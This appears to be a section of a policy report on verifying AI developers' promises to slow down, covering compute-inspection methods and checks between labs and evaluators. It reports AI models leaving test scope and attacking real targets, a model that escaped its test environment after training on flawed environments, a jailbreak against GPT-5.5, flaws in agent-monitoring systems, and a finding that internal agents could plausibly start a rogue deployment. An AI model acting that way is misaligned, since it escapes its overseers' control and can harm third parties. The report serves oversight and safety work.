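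The table supports the same conclusion. The promises that companies have started to carry out are mostly unconditional, while those that depend on rivals have either led to no action or, in Anthropic's February policy, made a pause less likely. This is weaker evidence against conditional promises than it seems, because companies take the easy steps alone and attach conditions to the hard ones. The 1958 moratorium shows that conditional promises can work. Eisenhower's offer set a starting date, a length and a condition that instruments could check. None of the AI developers' statements about slowing down has all three.

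#### Reasons that would survive a deal

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first depends on what others do, so the other two would still stand if China and every American company agreed to pause. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The same question is worth asking anyone who names a rival as the obstacle.

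Coordination with China may also be less necessary than people claim. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that it is necessary only if China might otherwise overtake the United States, and that people who insist on it sometimes also say China is far behind. If the American lead is large, American companies could slow down somewhat without coordinating with China. Amodei partly accepts this, since he argues that tighter export controls would preserve the lead and so give companies room to be careful.

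Critics of self-regulation also consider where the speaker stands in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the leader. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but rivals have good reason to discount what Anthropic says and look at what it gives up.

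#### How much a statement is worth

A simple example shows how much a developer should discount a rival's promise to slow down. Suppose the developer is initially 50 percent confident that the rival would really slow down if others did. Such a promise is easy to make, so perhaps 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of insincere ones would make it. Hearing it should raise the developer's confidence to only 53 percent. If 60 percent of sincere companies but only 10 percent of insincere ones would postpone a training run at their own expense, seeing a postponement should raise it from 50 to 86 percent. These figures are invented, but with almost any plausible figures the postponement would be stronger evidence than the promise, provided that the developer can confirm it happened.

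Several kinds of event would help to separate the two readings.

| Event | If the promise is sincere | If it is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals meet the stated condition | The company slows by a date it named beforehand | It finds a new condition |
| Somebody reports that a rival has cheated | It asks for evidence before reacting | It speeds up at once |
| Evaluators ask to see training schedules | It shows them | It cites trade secrets |
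| A law would bind every company equally | It supports the limits it said it wanted | It lobbies to weaken them |

The evidence so far on the last row is mixed. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in September, left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. That is believable for a bill drafted around the time of the first essay. But by the end of November Amodei was publicly asking for legislation with speed limits, so it would be much harder to explain a later Anthropic draft that left them out.

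A law would also remove the need to guess whether a rival is sincere, at least within one country. The US government has already shown that it can hold back particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Some critics want more than a legal limit on the pace of development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

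The first row of the table can't be tested until someone defines slowing down in a way that rivals can measure. Around the beginning of December, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time and suggested using the figure to help with pacing, according to a weekly round-up by thezvi. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. It would give developers a common number to put in a promise, but it describes a model before the training that teaches it to carry out tasks. A company could therefore keep its perplexity steady and still make its systems far more capable. OpenAI also calculates the figure itself, on models that its rivals can't examine.

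## Engineering studies of checking a rival's AI computing

Training an advanced AI model uses thousands of specialised chips for months, which is difficult to hide completely. A developer that can't examine its rival's models may therefore still be able to check how the rival uses its computers. Engineers have proposed ways to do this even between hostile states. How well these methods need to work depends on how much doubt a partner can tolerate.

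### How reliable a check has to be

In the hold-back agreement with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, holding back is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 75 percent likely to do the same. A developer that puts the chance at 70 percent and has no further evidence should go ahead for a certain 3, because holding back would bring an average of only 2.8.

Now suppose the developer can check the partner before deciding. The check never flags a partner that is holding back, but it misses some violators. Of 100 partners like this one, 70 hold back and pass the check, and 30 are violators. The developer can trust a clean result if the 70 make up at least 75 percent of the partners that pass, so on average no more than 23.3 violators can pass. The check therefore has to catch at least 6.7 of the 30, or about 22 percent.

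| Violators caught | Confidence after a clean result | Developer's average payoff | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 22% | 75% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 82% | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 96% | 3.61 | 0.61 |
| All | 100% | 3.70 | 0.70 |

At 50 percent detection, 85 of the 100 partners pass. The developer holds back with all 85, getting 4 from each of 70 and nothing from the other 15. It goes ahead against the 15 it caught, getting 3 from each. Its average is 3.25, so the check is worth 0.25.

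These figures assume that the check costs nothing, the result arrives before the developer has to choose, and the developer knows how often the check works. They also depend heavily on how many partners the developer has and how likely it initially thinks each one is to hold back. A developer that gave its only partner a 50 percent chance of holding back would need a check that catches 67 percent of violators. One with four partners, each 70 percent likely to hold back, would need a check that catches more than 80 percent. A check that catches half of violators becomes worthless if it also falsely accuses 36 percent of the partners that are holding back.

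The most doubtful assumption is that the partner doesn't adapt to the check. Suppose there are four ways to break the agreement, and the check catches 90 percent of violations for three of them but only 10 percent for the fourth. If violators chose at random, it would catch 70 percent of violations. But a violator that knows how the check works will choose the fourth way, so a developer that was 70 percent confident of the partner's compliance would be only 72 percent confident after a clean result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply the same reasoning to AI treaties and conclude that a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part.

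A partner may also adapt by deciding not to cheat. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, uses the standard rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the gain. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a partner gets 4 by waiting, 5 by going ahead unnoticed, and 3 if the developer notices and goes ahead as well. Cheating is therefore worse than waiting, on average, once the chance of detection is above 50 percent. A check that reliable would change the partner's behaviour as well as the developer's beliefs, if the partner knows about it.

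### What inspectors would have to establish

Most proposals focus on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power, and that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Like chips, electricity is physical, but it has so many other uses that inspectors would have to examine much more of a country's economy.

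Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A state might promise not to train new models on that scale and say that its data centres only run existing ones.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart says this could begin almost immediately if the states agreed. (The institute argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) Inspectors could also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. In the longer run, chips could show roughly where they are by how quickly they answer signals from several servers, although a well-resourced state could probably fake the answers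 of today's chips.

Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. If inspectors found all but 1 percent of those, about 40,000 chips would still be missing, enough for large-scale work.

Inspectors then have to account for how the chips they have found were used. A site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. If the declared work accounts for only 855,000 of them, the other 45,000 could be 500 chips that spent the whole period on undeclared work. Inspectors could estimate total use from the site's power consumption, but with a 5 percent error they couldn't tell whether those 500 chips were busy or idle.

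Inspectors also have to confirm that the chips did the declared work and not some other work of the same size. They could rerun random pieces of the declared work on machines they trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 1 record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one. The total number of records makes no difference. By the same formula, about 250 checks would give the 22 percent chance of detection in the example above. But random checks only cover the records that a site hands over, so they can't find an undeclared site.

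Finally, an honest declaration can describe forbidden work, so inspectors have to test the declared models and data against the rules. Better access wouldn't solve every problem. MIRI notes that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and a limit on computing power may miss the danger it was meant to prevent. Two states could also pass every inspection while doing different things because they read the same rule differently, as the developer and its contractor did with the word "isolated".

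### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. They designed each layer to cover every task from finding the chips to testing the models, so that if one layer failed, the others would still work.

| Layer | What it observes | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that each chip processes | Potentially anything, if the chip has a security flaw | Some features exist, but probably can't withstand a state |
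| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Traffic that the taps can't reach or decrypt | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, plus re-running samples of work | Power use and other measurements; whether results can be reproduced | Small amounts of undeclared work | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Projects run by a few loyal people | Could start with little preparation |
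| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People who lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and informants | Well-guarded projects | In use already, but hard for other countries to confirm |

In principle, the chips themselves offer the most detailed evidence. A chip that runs only approved system software could keep a signed record of everything it did. However, the inspected state would own the chips, and the inspecting state might not trust their manufacturer. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Companies usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

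Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because they are separate devices. Both states could examine a simple sensor much more easily than an advanced chip, and technicians could add it to existing machines. But precise measurements might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people share the secret. OpenAI lists 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google lists 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 94 percent. With 25 people, the chance falls to 22 percent, and with ten it is below 10 percent. A state would also choose those ten for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowing to become a weaker check as AI does more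 of the work of building AI, because fewer people will need to know.

#### Are the layers independent?

Two layers that each catch half of violators together catch 75 percent if their failures are independent. If they always miss the same violators, the second layer adds nothing. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a whistleblower and a power meter. The claim is harder to accept for the three layers that rely on people, because a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once.

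The layers can strengthen one another. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them could become an informant. Evading one layer would therefore often increase the risk of being caught by another.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the six independently produced false alarms for 5 percent of compliant partners, 26 percent would set off at least one. A state that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses, starting with a request for an explanation and going as far as partial penalties or a temporary shutdown of the computers in question. But Cankaya points out that a violator who can always blame a malfunction has less to fear from being caught. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on an investigation that reliably attributes an alarm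 to either error or malice. The time the investigation takes would count towards the detection lag, which can only be so long under the economists' pacing model.

### Which agreements could states verify, and when?

Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. They sort the agreements that states might want into five families and judge whether states could verify each one immediately or after five years of serious effort.

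| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Telling other states about AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to dangerous computing | No | Maybe |
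| Regulate | Rules for work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

A joint slowdown is in the same category as the rules for data centres, which states couldn't verify when the report came out. The agreements they could already verify require much less restraint.

Harack and colleagues tested their proposals against four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover this work. If the proposals succeed under these conditions, they should also succeed under easier ones. However, Harack and colleagues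 also assume that governments will want to build the system, and admit that without political will most AI computing will remain unverifiable.

Scher and Thiergart examined a narrower set of tasks: locating chips, confirming that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certifying the results of model tests. Because training requires chips to exchange data very quickly, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Inspectors could also learn to recognise training from its patterns of power use and network traffic. These outside signs reveal few secrets but become less reliable if developers find ways to train with slower connections.

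The studies agree on the order in which checks could become available. States could begin with visits and interviews. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices outside the chips after "as little as several months of focused efforts". Security features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design and produce new chips, and customers would have to replace their old ones.

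There is much less evidence about cost. Cankaya's target is for a system to add less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, to the cost of the hardware it monitors. Harack and colleagues say the cost of their network-based system is still an open question.

Harack and colleagues also disagree with the other studies about the security features in today's chips. They see potential for a rapid rollout because some leading chips already have these features. Baker and colleagues think states could probably break them, and MIRI has similar doubts. The doubters have the better case when the agreement is between great powers, given how often researchers have found flaws. Harack and colleagues put resistance to sophisticated attacks first on their own list of research needs.

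The studies share contributors, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's. The field is small, so several of its reports share ideas and reviewers, like the sources in the opening section that repeated one another. A more sceptical review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as reliable metering inside chips.

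### The problem of secrets

The main objection to inspection is that it can make the inspected state less secure. Coe and Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy. If no arrangement does both, the states keep arming even though they would all prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman trace the problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great-power rivalry of the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War.

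In the worked example, a small expected loss from leaked secrets may be enough to prevent a deal. A check that catches half of violators is worth 0.25 to the developer. If its partner demands the same access in return, and the developer expects to lose more than 0.25 from leaked secrets, it should refuse both inspections, unless it also gains by convincing the partner of its own good behaviour. Even a perfect check would be worth only 0.70.

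AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because a model is a file that someone could copy, whereas an inspector counting missiles can't take one away. Some checks expose much less than others. A list of data centres is not very sensitive, and under the INF Treaty the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missiles were. But to find out exactly what the chips were doing, inspectors would need model weights and training code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns.

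#### Checking data without seeing it

Harack and colleagues propose a way to test secret data without giving it to the inspecting state:

1. While the data centre works, equipment calculates a short code from each batch of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but if anyone later changes the data, it will no longer match.
2. The inspecting state receives the codes and nothing else.
3. Later, it selects some of the codes. The inspected state takes the matching data to a neutral data centre that the two states have built together and both guard.
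4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

If each of 3,200 tests released only a pass or fail result, the inspecting state would learn at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. That is about as much as a short paragraph of text, whereas a large model can take up a terabyte.

The codes could come from security features inside the chips or from separate equipment on the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that the system doesn't depend on a single kind of hardware. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a small trial of a version of the chip-based approach, using existing chip features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology.

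The second approach is difficult because each state may distrust a device made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that handles all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and needs no processor trusted by both sides. Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so each state gets its own copy of what the other's equipment sends. The inspected state can see that only codes are leaving, and the inspecting state can confirm that nobody has altered them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they haven't tested the design in hardware. They also expect a determined state could still get some information past the gateway.

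An inspected state that can read the neutral data centre's tests in advance may prepare its model to pass them. But if the tests are kept secret, the state has to worry that they will extract more than the agreement allows. Strict limits on what may leave the building reduce that risk without making the tests public.

The two states could also agree to delay inspections until the secrets have lost some of their value. Harack and colleagues list the length of this delay as something to negotiate. A long delay would make inspection more acceptable but would give a violator more time to build a lead.

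None of these methods helps with data centres that the inspecting state doesn't know about. Replying to a critic in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya conceded that secret sites were a very important problem and said the solutions were more political than technical. Since a violator will look for the weakest part of the system, better equipment in known data centres may mostly encourage it to build a hidden one. States would then depend on chip records, informants and intelligence to find it.

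### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI and discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Krawec's view of feasibility |
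|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, company announcements, research papers and shipping records about AI | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's legal duties | Companies publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because it depends on the companies |
| Complete list of the nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand it |

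The tools that are easiest to introduce would do the least to reassure a suspicious rival. A public database omits anything kept secret, and a company breaking an agreement can leave the violation out of its voluntary reports. A complete hardware list could reveal that chips are missing, but someone would first need the authority to require it.

The weaker tools are more useful in combination. The IAEA compares states' reports with its inspectors' findings and information from other sources. For AI, a shipping record in a public database might show that a data centre had received chips missing from its official list. The work need not take much staff time. The IAEA's software collects new items twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting them.

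Some IAEA practices that Krawec doesn't discuss in detail could also be used for AI. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre's design for hidden rooms during construction, and using cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. They also note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An international AI inspectorate would probably need the same help, even though accepting it might make the inspectorate look less neutral.

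The IAEA's measurements of nuclear material are harder to copy for AI. Nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal by finding and weighing material, because a stock of weapons-grade plutonium is suspicious in itself. AI inspectors who have found every chip still have to work out what the chips have been running, since the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to train a forbidden model the next.

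### The first pilots

Two companies were building small versions of these systems in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes one that records the network traffic of a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and reruns some of the work to see whether it matches. Amodo hopes such systems could eventually show that a data centre is only running models and not training them, or that a company is using a model that has passed agreed tests.

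The other pilot is more relevant to partners that adapt. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment for two servers, with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat the checks while the servers do their normal work. Lucid won't see the institute's plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the checks fail.

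An independent team that studies a system and attacks its weakest point simulates a rival state much better than randomly chosen violations do. The team is still an easier opponent than a state, because the project lasts only 18 months and a state could spend years preparing.

Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. One difficulty is the margin of error. Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent, which is less than two chips' worth on sixteen chips but up to 20,000 chips' worth at a site with 200,000, enough to hide a large-scale project.

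Neither company reports results, and both have an interest in presenting the field as promising. Lucid does acknowledge gaps, citing a progress review by Amodo which found that the algorithms had advanced well, but that work on secure computers for re-running jobs, reliable installation and physical security was behind schedule. Attack tests of the re-running method hadn't started. Until engineers finish this work, states that want to verify a slowdown will have to rely mainly on site visits, informants and intelligence.

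## Checks between companies that build, test and run AI systems together

A developer can check whether its contractor's test machines can reach the internet by having someone log in to one and try to open a web page. This requires no treaty or special chips. Companies that already work together can run many checks this simple because they have contracts, shared machines and staff who talk to each other. Anthropic and Irregular had all of these but still missed an open connection for months, apparently because both took it for granted that the machines were isolated.

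### From assumption to test

Partners can make an assumption checkable in five steps. For the assumption that a test environment has no internet access, the steps might look like this:

1. Write the assumption down precisely enough that it could be false. "The environment is isolated" leaves room for a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic. "No machine the model can use can exchange data with anything outside the test network, except the model's own interface" does not.
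2. Name its owner. One engineer at the contractor is responsible for making the statement true, and one at the developer has to see the evidence. If the job belongs to both companies in general, each may leave it to the other.
3. Choose a test that would fail if the assumption were false. A short program inside the environment, under the settings of the real run, tries to reach several outside addresses.
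4. Set when to repeat the test. Irregular's settings vary from one exercise to the next, so the program should run before every evaluation and after any change to the network.
5. Agree on what stops. If the program gets through, the run doesn't start. If outside traffic appears later, the run ends at once and the contractor warns every other customer that uses the same environment.

Choosing the test takes the most thought. Irregular's good faith and the wording of Anthropic's prompt would have been the same whether the connection was open or closed, so neither was evidence of isolation. Running a program that tries to connect does distinguish the two cases, provided the program works. A broken program would also fail to connect, so somebody should first check that it can connect from a machine known to be online.

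The developer can make the connection test the first command of each run. The output then comes back over the same link as the model's answers, so the developer can read it without asking the contractor. A dishonest contractor could fake the output, but the faults of 2026 appear to have been unintentional.

The argument for testing the connection relies on hindsight, since nobody has published accident rates for evaluations with and without such a test.

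### Matching assumptions with guarantees

Systems engineers address the same problem with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. A pump might guarantee a certain pressure, provided its power supply stays within a certain range. Before engineers connect two components, they check that each one's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions.

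In the contractor test, the developer assumed that no traffic could pass in either direction, but the contractor guaranteed only that none could come in. Anyone comparing the two statements would have seen, without visiting the machines, that the guarantee was too weak. The contractor also makes assumptions, for example that the developer will tell it which exercises need internet access. If the developer has never promised to do so, the comparison will reveal that gap too. The partners still need the connection test, because comparing statements can't show that either company does what it has guaranteed.

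Promises that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose two developers each promise to wait another day as long as the other has waited so far. If both are waiting on the first day, these promises keep them waiting. But if each promises only to start slowing down once the other has started, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. The statements Hassabis and Amodei made at Davos have this weakness, which a fixed starting date would remove.

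Engineers can prove mathematically that some software components meet their guarantees, but nobody can do that for a company. The case for using these contracts between AI developers therefore rests on analogy.

### What the companies changed after the incidents

Anthropic has published the most detailed changes. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

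- The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model under test first tries to break out, under close supervision and without internet access. It has orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that the exercise can be solved.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

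Some evidence supports the rule about solvable exercises. In five of the six runs that Anthropic disclosed in July, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to a real one.

The practice break-outs need many attempts. If a model finds a way out in one run in 1,000, ten attempts have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Anthropic also advises partners to test at length, because evaluations can involve thousands of runs.

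Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." If somebody leaves a connection open, that instruction is still correct, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may persuade the model that whatever it finds is part of the simulation. Clear instructions aren't always enough. In the July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but AISI still found 19 events in which models went too far, as OpenAI reported. AISI thinks one cause may have been that nobody had told the models how they could use the internet.

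Most of these practices rely on the contractor to check itself. The published list doesn't require a tester to send Anthropic the result of the connection test. A written commitment is better than an unspoken assumption, because the two companies can at least discover that they read it differently, but Anthropic would still have to take the contractor's word. Anthropic can check more independently by monitoring its own transcripts while a test is running. In July it promised to do more of this monitoring, along with "more rigorous assurance work" on its suppliers.

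OpenAI announced a review of its own arrangements. It chose the subjects well, including how it agrees on scope and isolation with testers, when a test must stop, and how partners report incidents to each other, but a review is only the start of a check. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began a white paper on safe testing. Customers can check the repair themselves, rather than rely on Irregular's account, by trying to connect to the internet from its machines.

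There is much less to go on from Meta and Google, whose public comments on their own incidents give a partner nothing to test.

### A check expires when the system changes

In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking skills that OpenAI was about to release publicly. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not verify whether the final configuration was effective.

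The public therefore had an independent result only for a configuration that OpenAI had replaced, and had to take OpenAI's word for the one it released. Transformer notes that the updated safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. Changing the safeguards was clearly the right response to a jailbreak, but even a justified revision means that the earlier check no longer describes the current system.

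Partners can limit this problem with fixed versions, notice of changes and repeat tests.

A fixed version is a record of exactly what the assessor tested. For a safeguard, that record has to include not only the model but also the filters and account rules, because the company runs them on its own servers and can change them in minutes. A fingerprint of the model file would be the same before and after such a change.

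When a company gives notice of a change, its partner learns that an old result may no longer apply. The partners have to agree in advance which changes require notice, or the company that makes a change will also decide whether it matters.

A repeat test has to look for new attacks as well as retry the old one. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, averaging one every six hours, and the repair fixed one jailbreak without making others harder to find. A second team would still have a 37 percent chance of finding nothing in six hours, and would need 18 hours to reduce that chance to 5 percent. A retest that is as long as the original and finds nothing is therefore rather weak evidence that the safeguards have improved.

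Freezing a system leaves known holes in its safeguards unfixed. Partners could allow urgent repairs immediately, require notice within a day, and treat the new version as unverified until somebody has tested it. OpenAI already had a programme that gave vetted users more access to cyber functions, and it could have kept the riskiest functions inside that programme until AISI had finished a second test.

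How often to repeat a check depends on how quickly its result is likely to go out of date. Suppose a perfect inspection shows that a partner is holding back, and the partner then has a 1 percent chance each week of no longer doing so. The developer's confidence falls to the hold-back agreement's 75 percent threshold after nearly 29 weeks. If the weekly chance is 5 percent, it reaches that threshold in less than six weeks.

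In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its own training environments for about a month and retested them. These environments are simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and reward. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review. Some faults remained because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

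Anthropic then trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what such faults do. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Neither Anthropic's public models nor this model before the extra training misbehaved to the same degree. This is fairly good evidence that catching flawed environments matters, although Anthropic ran both the check and the experiment. It doesn't show that retesting works equally well when one company depends on another to report the changes.

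### Assessors inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company can see a safeguard change as it happens, without waiting for the company to tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September, and these could address part of the GPT-5.5 problem.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level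 access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. For a 2025 review, METR had relied on documents from Anthropic, written answers and interviews with key staff.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. They are narrower, as the terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
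|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Some data off limits; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with access to be agreed |
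| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms let it publish what an employee told it in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

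Critics think OpenAI has provided far less than the employee-level access that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Their dismissals, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside safety researchers, may also discourage current employees from talking. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says that this is a first phase and that assessors get source code, training data and unreleased versions of models as each assessment requires.

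None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi also points out. For a partner in a slowdown, this is the most important gap. A rival would probably learn little from the projects about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to wait. METR's work at Anthropic does cover practices, and training dates aren't among the subjects reported as off limits. METR could presumably confirm in a single sentence whether Anthropic had left its next pre-training run until January, without telling rivals how good the model was.

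#### What inside access has found so far

Assessors with inside access have found faults that companies had missed. In March, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise between July 21 and August 11. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they also found new vulnerabilities.

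OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the exercise, so the assessors judged it as it stood on July 21. OpenAI later told them it had repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. In the GPT-5.5 case too, OpenAI vouched for a newer version than the one outsiders had tested. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the assessors couldn't disclose the redactions on their own.

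Outside assessors also have limited time and staff. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had three researchers and six days on site. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of the researchers described as often wrong or overconfident. This left the assessors relying on AI work that they couldn't fully check either. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The number needed depends on the question. Six people are far too few to review everything Anthropic does, but they could probably establish whether it has started a training run that occupies thousands of chips.

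No embedded evaluator has yet had to catch a company breaking a promise to its rivals, so the claim that evaluators would do so is untested.

### One assessor at four rivals

METR's pilot report of May 2026 comes closest to a common check on several competing developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally between February 16 and March 16. METR tested their most capable internal models and saw confidential information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), it concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

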